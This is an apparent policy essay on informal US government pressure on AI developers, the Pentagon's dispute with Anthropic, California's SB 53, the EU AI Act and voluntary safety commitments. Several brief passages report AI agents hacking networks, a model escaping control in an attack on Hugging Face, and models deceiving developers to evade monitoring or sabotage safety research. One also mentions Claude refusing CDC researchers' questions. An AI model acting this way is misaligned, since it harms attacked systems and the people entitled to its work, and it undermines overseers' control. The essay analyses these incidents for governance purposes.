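None of these episodes depended on a government contract. Axios lists purchasing rules among the administration's tools, but its example, a General Services Administration proposal, concerned the privacy and security of government data. Contracts may still have influenced companies privately, since a developer that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

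### A threat of legislation that the president opposed

At the conference where he promised the list of laws, Michael also warned that if companies didn't earn the public's confidence, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could "kill the industry". This was the usual background threat, except that Michael's administration was trying to prevent such a law. Companies had to treat his warning as a prediction about Congress, because the president was more likely to veto a strict bill than to ask for one.

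For most of the year, the prospect of new regulation was not very alarming for AI developers. Members of both parties had introduced an AI safety bill in the House, but Axios described Congress in June as "frozen" on AI as the midterm elections approached. Trump had cancelled even a voluntary order after a telephone call. In October the force he had created to deal with AI's risks began its work without discussing new rules.

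The administration was also trying to override state AI laws. The Justice Department's new task force took over the work of a unit formed in January to challenge such laws in court. If the challenges succeeded and Congress passed nothing, developers would face fewer binding duties and so have less reason to accept voluntary ones. But many companies want a single national law instead of differing state laws, and members of Congress could demand safety duties in return.

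Anthropic proposed a similar bargain. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. In exchange, it would override some state laws on the same subjects. The government could halt a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

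Only the Commerce Department could seek such a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules, and it had called for some before the June controls. But it had also just learned what officials could do to a company without going to court, and the draft would make such action harder if it applied to export licences.

The November midterm elections made legislation more likely, though any law probably won't be strict. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and considers AI one of the world's most pressing problems, wants Congress to act but expects the president's veto to remain a serious obstacle.

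If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks that whistleblower protections and a duty to report incidents to Congress might attract that much support. This makes the threat of a reporting law much more believable to a developer than the threat of a law that lets officials block releases. It also makes voluntary reporting sensible for the developer to offer now.

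### Productive for whom?

Altman's praise for the GPT-5.6 talks was not unusual; Axios reported that companies and the government were congratulating each other on a successful collaboration. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, said the administration's efforts were right "given where things are", but said the country should never have reached that point, which he blamed on years of failure to pass basic technology laws.

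Critics mostly objected to how officials made their decisions. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said there was "far too much confusion" about the White House's vetting process. Axios wrote that without clear rules, companies had to navigate personalities and politics as well as policy. When the May order fell through, Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who had called access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". They supported the voluntary review and thought that cancelling it would leave the government to improvise in a crisis. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic within about a month.

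These judgements can be reconciled, because talks can be productive for the people taking part and still leave everyone else unable to tell what was agreed. A large developer can afford lawyers and contact officials directly, while a smaller one has to guess at the standard.

A strong government testing centre could have made the process depend less on personal connections. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an operating budget of $15 million, less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated it needed to do the work Trump's AI action plan assigned it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its annual allocation lower, at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

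The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

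Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that the White House would alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. If the centre published its test results, outsiders could judge whether that was happening. While it publishes nothing, a company that says its model passed a government review is asking the public to trust both the company and the White House.

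## Legal limits on informal government pressure

A developer can sometimes sue officials it believes have gone too far. Its chances depend partly on whether the officials threatened it or only tried to persuade it, and partly on whether they wanted to control what someone said.

### Persuasion and coercion

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people from indecent publications sent notices to a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it considered objectionable. The commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what the firm had done in response, and the firm stopped selling the listed books.

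The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, and it argued that it only gave advice. The Court ruled that it had run a system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers also had no hearing before their books went on the list. Likewise, an official who cannot block an AI model's release won't be protected by her lack of formal power if a company reasonably expects her to bring in someone who has that power.

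*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her regulatory power over insurers to punish the NRA for its advocacy. It also said that she was free to criticize the NRA forcefully. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo personally, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. An official who did the same today would find that defence harder to use.

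In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the users could not show that officials had caused particular removals or would cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

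An official may say on television that a named developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But she would be in legal trouble for telling the developer's cloud provider that an investigation into the provider would go better if it dropped the developer over the developer's political views. If her criticism led the developer to make its chatbot more cautious, users who disliked the change would struggle to sue, because they would have to show that the developer had not changed its mind on its own. A developer that officials had punished directly would not have to show this.

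### Which demands touch speech

These cases all concern speech, but many safety demands concern conduct, such as protecting model weights, testing a model before release or shutting down an agent that has broken into someone's network. The First Amendment gives developers little protection against such demands, though an official still needs legal authority to impose any penalty.

A demand to publish test results affects speech, but since 1985 the Supreme Court has given governments considerable room to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A test score probably fits that description better than a statement that the company's product could end civilisation.

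Demands about a model's answers are harder to classify. If officials told a developer to make its chatbot kinder to the president, they would be trying to control political expression. But courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

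A government demand about a company's conduct can also become a dispute about its speech. Officials may be free to stop buying from a company that refuses their terms, but they cannot lawfully punish it for publicly explaining why it refused.

### A rule that nobody adopted

Federal agencies normally make binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and gives reasons for its final version. Companies harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

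A threat can have the same effect as a rule without any of these steps. Courts generally review only final agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a telephone call usually has none. A company that complies may never have a decision to challenge, and one that refuses may have to wait for a penalty before it can sue. The president is not an "agency" under the act, so it largely doesn't cover his requests. Congress also exempted export controls from most of the act, including its provisions on court review, which made the June controls on Anthropic's models an unusually convenient tool.

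Putting a demand in writing makes it easier to challenge. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court struck down EPA guidance because the agency's staff treated it as binding, even though the agency had described it as non-binding. A developer can't easily bring such a case over a review framework that the White House keeps private.

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, applied this objection to the 2023 White House commitments. They argued that companies had not really volunteered, since the White House had planned the event and probably offered concessions or made threats in private. They thought the government should have passed a law or explained in public how it would enforce a regulation. They offered no evidence of a particular threat. They also doubted that the FTC could enforce an agreement it was not a party to,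 though it would not need to be a party to bring a deception case. Their point about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders could not find out what officials had offered or threatened.

Wu favoured threats in fast-changing industries because an agency can revise them more easily than a formal rule. Critics reply that warnings escape judicial review and favour companies with access to officials. Both points seem right. One phone call from David Sacks helped sink the May 2026 executive order, and a small developer could not have made that call. But Wu's argument for temporary warnings doesn't justify keeping them secret, since an agency can publish a warning in a day.

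### The Pentagon's demand

The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* warns that governments can threaten regulation or withhold benefits to make AI companies adapt their models to official objectives. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest American example. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government did not dispute them.

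In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these limits publicly, so they were a stated safety objective as well as contract terms.

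That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

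Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and a ban on companies that do business with the military doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who later agreed to design an incident-reporting process for AI developers. In the memo, dated 2 March, three days after the announcements, he argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the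 contract that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

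| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law requires a bad one | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Serious enough to make its action unlawful | Harmless, because following them would not have changed the decision |
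| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Kept Anthropic's products out of Pentagon contract work |

Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had dropped its claim to the contrary. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose "sweeping penalties" on Anthropic mainly for criticizing it.

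The D.C. Circuit applied the 2018 act and did not say that Lin had misread the statute in her case. The act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

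The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions, and partly on a report that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin had discussed what seem to be the same two events and found them unpersuasive. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling because she thought the 2018 act, too, required malicious intent.

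Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic's win in California does not lift the remaining ban, because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

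### Pressure to drop a safety promise

Anthropic lost government business because it kept a safety promise. Informal pressure can help enforce safety goals by making it more expensive to break a promise, but the Pentagon's pressure had the opposite effect. In the earlier invented example, a company kept a promise that cost it 50 because breaking it would have cost 54. A government penalty of 5 for keeping the promise would have reversed that decision.

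The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply well beyond surveillance and weapons. Developers carry out many of their safety commitments by training models to refuse dangerous requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude any supplier whose safeguards it reasonably thought might interfere with its work. It probably wouldn't object to most safeguards, but a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to promise fewer safeguards.

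The Pentagon has a serious argument for buying from another supplier, but that argument does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for their own unrelated work. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Hegseth's attempt to restrict contractors, however, resembled the conduct alleged in *Vullo*, because both involved an official using power over other companies to isolate a critic.

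### Keeping officials answerable

Officials could accept some limits on informal pressure and still act faster than a legislature. The time limits suggested here are illustrative.

Officials could publish criteria stating which test results or broken promises will lead to a demand, and what a company must do to end it. In June, Anthropic and the government had no such standard for jailbreaks. Writing one might take several months, but it would save officials time in each later case. They would still need an exception for unforeseen dangers.

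Officials could also put every demand in writing, with the legal authority behind it, the deadline and the consequence of refusing. Writing this down might take a day. They could keep the document secret until the company had fixed a security flaw, and then publish it. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in a meeting, so Lin had to rely on the account of Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute.

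Equal treatment would mean that officials make the same demand of every developer in the same position, or explain in writing why not. Checking whether rivals' models share a flaw could take weeks, so in an emergency officials might have to act against one company first and check the others afterwards. Equal treatment does not protect a company from a demand that applies to everyone, even a bad one, so it would not have helped Anthropic much. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" term into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

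An informal demand might lapse after 60 days unless officials renewed it with reasons or began to make a formal rule. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, by contrast, was permanent. An expiry date would not slow officials down at first, but renewals would take staff time, and a company might stall in the hope that the demand would lapse.

Letting the company challenge a penalty would add the most delay. Before officials imposed the penalty, the company might get ten days to see the evidence and respond to it at a hearing run by someone who had not made the demand. Ten days is too long if a model is attacking a hospital's network, so officials would then need the power to act first and hold the hearing immediately afterwards. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so a ten-day wait would have caused it very little difficulty.

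The 2018 act already required the Pentagon to follow certain procedures before excluding a supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court found the Pentagon had not complied but treated the failure as harmless. Procedural safeguards therefore need to specify what happens when officials ignore them. For example, a penalty on a supplier could lapse automatically if officials skipped a required hearing.

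A president could order agencies to adopt all of these limits at any time. But executive orders usually state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court, and the same president or a later one can revoke them.

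## What a statute adds to a company's own commitments

A statute, unlike an executive order, binds companies and officials until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California, New York and the European Union have passed statutes covering the most capable AI models, but all three leave developers to decide much of what counts as safe enough.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its central rule requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

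The act covers companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The framework duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of models used only within the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model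 carries out without human oversight.

The act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

A large developer that breaks its published framework violates the act. The FTC would have to show that a broken safety promise was likely to affect consumers' choices, but California's attorney general would only have to show that the company did not follow its framework. The act separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

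A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. In its report, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today if the model met the computing threshold. Calling the release experimental would not necessarily excuse the delay, because a model counts as deployed under the act once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is to develop or evaluate the model.

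The company can still change its framework. If it makes a material change on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish the new text with a justification. It needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to announce the change when it makes it. The act is unclear about which version binds the company before it publishes the new one.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially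 increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will get an annual summary without names.

SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so this provision would not clearly have protected the OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

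The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher contrasts this with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a court's finding that a company broke its own framework might hurt it more, through lost trust and further lawsuits, than the penalty itself.

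SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A company that signed a contract on the terms the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic probably could not cite the act as a reason to keep its own limits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same model but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar measure. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that neither California's law nor New York's lets regulators halt a release or requires particular safeguards.

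### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act writes the basic duties into law. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

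A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories write a safety framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, but it must still meet the act's duties and show by other means that it does. If a signatory weakens its framework, the AI Office can decide that the new version no longer satisfies the law. That decision may be hard to defend in court because, according to Just Security, neither the act nor the guidance on it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk.

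Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings about the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies did tell the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before making them public that summer (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)).

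The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These requests are binding, and a company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

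The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves: how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these gave no overall picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report does not solve that problem, though the duty to monitor models might.

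The Commission may also have to defend its authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and several of the attacks happened during testing. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge that interpretation.

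When Virkkunen described the November questions, the Commission was still analysing the companies' first replies. She said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow. The statute had given officials a right to answers, but they had not yet shown that they could make a company change its conduct.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of violating the new law by breaking its own framework.

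OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out that capability and treated the model as High as a precaution.

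OpenAI then activated safeguards against people who might misuse the model. According to the Midas Project, the framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

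OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53. It called the relevant wording in the framework "ambiguous" and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

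The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

SB 53 lets a court settle this kind of argument. The act's good-faith exception covers a company's statements, not its compliance with its framework, so an honest misreading would not necessarily excuse OpenAI if a judge preferred the Midas Project's interpretation. But the Midas Project cannot bring the case itself. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

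The outcome was therefore inconclusive, and there is little sign that the statute changed it. OpenAI released the model and stood by its own reading, much as xAI had done before the law existed, when critics pointed to its honesty threshold. But the statute meant that OpenAI also had to defend its conduct as lawful, and the attorney general could act if he disagreed.

The dispute may also discourage developers from rating their models cautiously. OpenAI rated the model High partly out of caution, and that rating exposed it to an accusation of breaking the law. Another company with equally uncertain test results might choose the lower rating, or rewrite its framework so that a High rating requires less of the company.

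California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims under general law, for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither remedy, so in this case general law could cost OpenAI far more than the AI statute. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

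Enforcement under general law also began fairly quickly, though a judgment could still take years. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, and the lawsuit came about four months after the attack (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

### Who can lower the goal

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much less detailed than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. By her account, only the framework became legally binding, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

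If she is right, Anthropic did not need to change its legal commitments when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse that decision, but the institute can only criticize. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a false claim that Anthropic had followed its voluntary policy, but not to a decision to weaken that policy.

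Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosts it. Readers can see the company's list of changes up to July 2026 but can't check it against the earlier texts.

| | Publicity | General law | Framework-based statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The company | Mostly the company, though bans on unfair practices and public nuisance apply regardless | The company, within subjects or duties set by the legislature |
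| Who checks it | Journalists, monitors and any evaluators the company lets in | Regulators, attorneys general and investors, through subpoenas and lawsuits | California's attorney general, or the EU's AI Office, which can test models itself |
| Penalty | Lost trust, staff or business | Court orders, repayments and damages, which can reach billions | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU |
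| Speed of change | Days or weeks for a missing document, often never for a costly promise | Months to a lawsuit, usually years to a judgment | Fixed deadlines for reports, but little evidence yet on how fast other conduct changes |
| Can the company lower the goal? | Yes, at any time | Yes, for the future, unless a court order or settlement fixes it | Yes in California, with published reasons. In the EU it can change its framework but not its legal duties |

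The largest difference is between the two statutes. California requires a company to keep its current safety commitments, whatever they are, while the EU also requires those commitments to be adequate. The EU's law is stronger as written, but enforcing it depends on officials who can judge whether a safeguard is adequate and persuade a court.

### Do voluntary commitments help or delay legislation?

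Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that these commitments let companies test safety standards before legislators make them compulsory. SB 53 is good evidence for this. The legislature said in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough. Most of what companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 is in the act, which passed 16 months later.

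| Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | They must describe how they define and assess thresholds |
| Explain changes in approach | They must publish a justification within 30 days |
| Report on models' capabilities and risks | They must publish a report by the time they deploy a model |
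| Do not develop or deploy a model that stays above the threshold | No such duty, unless the company's framework contains one |

The promises to write and publish documents became law, but the promise in the last row, the only one that could force a company to give up a model, did not. Companies may have tested the standards that were easiest to meet, and legislators then copied them.

Critics argue that voluntary commitments delay legislation by reducing the pressure to pass it, as the theory of legislative threats predicts. The American federal record fits this, since Congress has still not passed a law to replace the commitments that companies made to the White House as a stopgap in 2023. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Trump signed the 2026 accord after an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. His administration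 was therefore offering a voluntary pledge while opposing binding rules.

But the delay has other explanations. Just Security attributes Congress's inaction to partisanship, disputes over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing to China. Congress has also been slow to regulate technology companies that made no comparable pledges, so it might well have passed nothing even without the pledges. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, while companies were making promises in Washington and Seoul, which shows that such promises do not always stop a determined legislature.

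Voluntary commitments might also weaken a law without delaying it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. SB 53 followed a year later and relied on companies' own frameworks. Gallagher thinks legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to pass anything. Without those frameworks, California might have passed a stronger law or none at all, and we can't tell which from the veto alone. Critics of SB 1047 had objected to its use of computing power as a measure of risk and to its effect on open models, not that it gave voluntary promises too little time.

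Visible failures seem to have influenced the timing of legislation more than the pledges did. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large developers immediately, citing safety incidents at several companies and warnings from insiders (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Newsom signed two more AI safety bills around the same time. The White House accord did not stop either effort, though it may have made Congress feel less urgency.

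Voluntary commitments appear to have influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. The wording of today's commitments therefore matters even to people who expect legislation, because a vague clause may end up in a statute. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a possible strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Under a similar arrangement for AI, experts could update the standards without waiting for a new law, and a developer could not lower them by editing its own framework.
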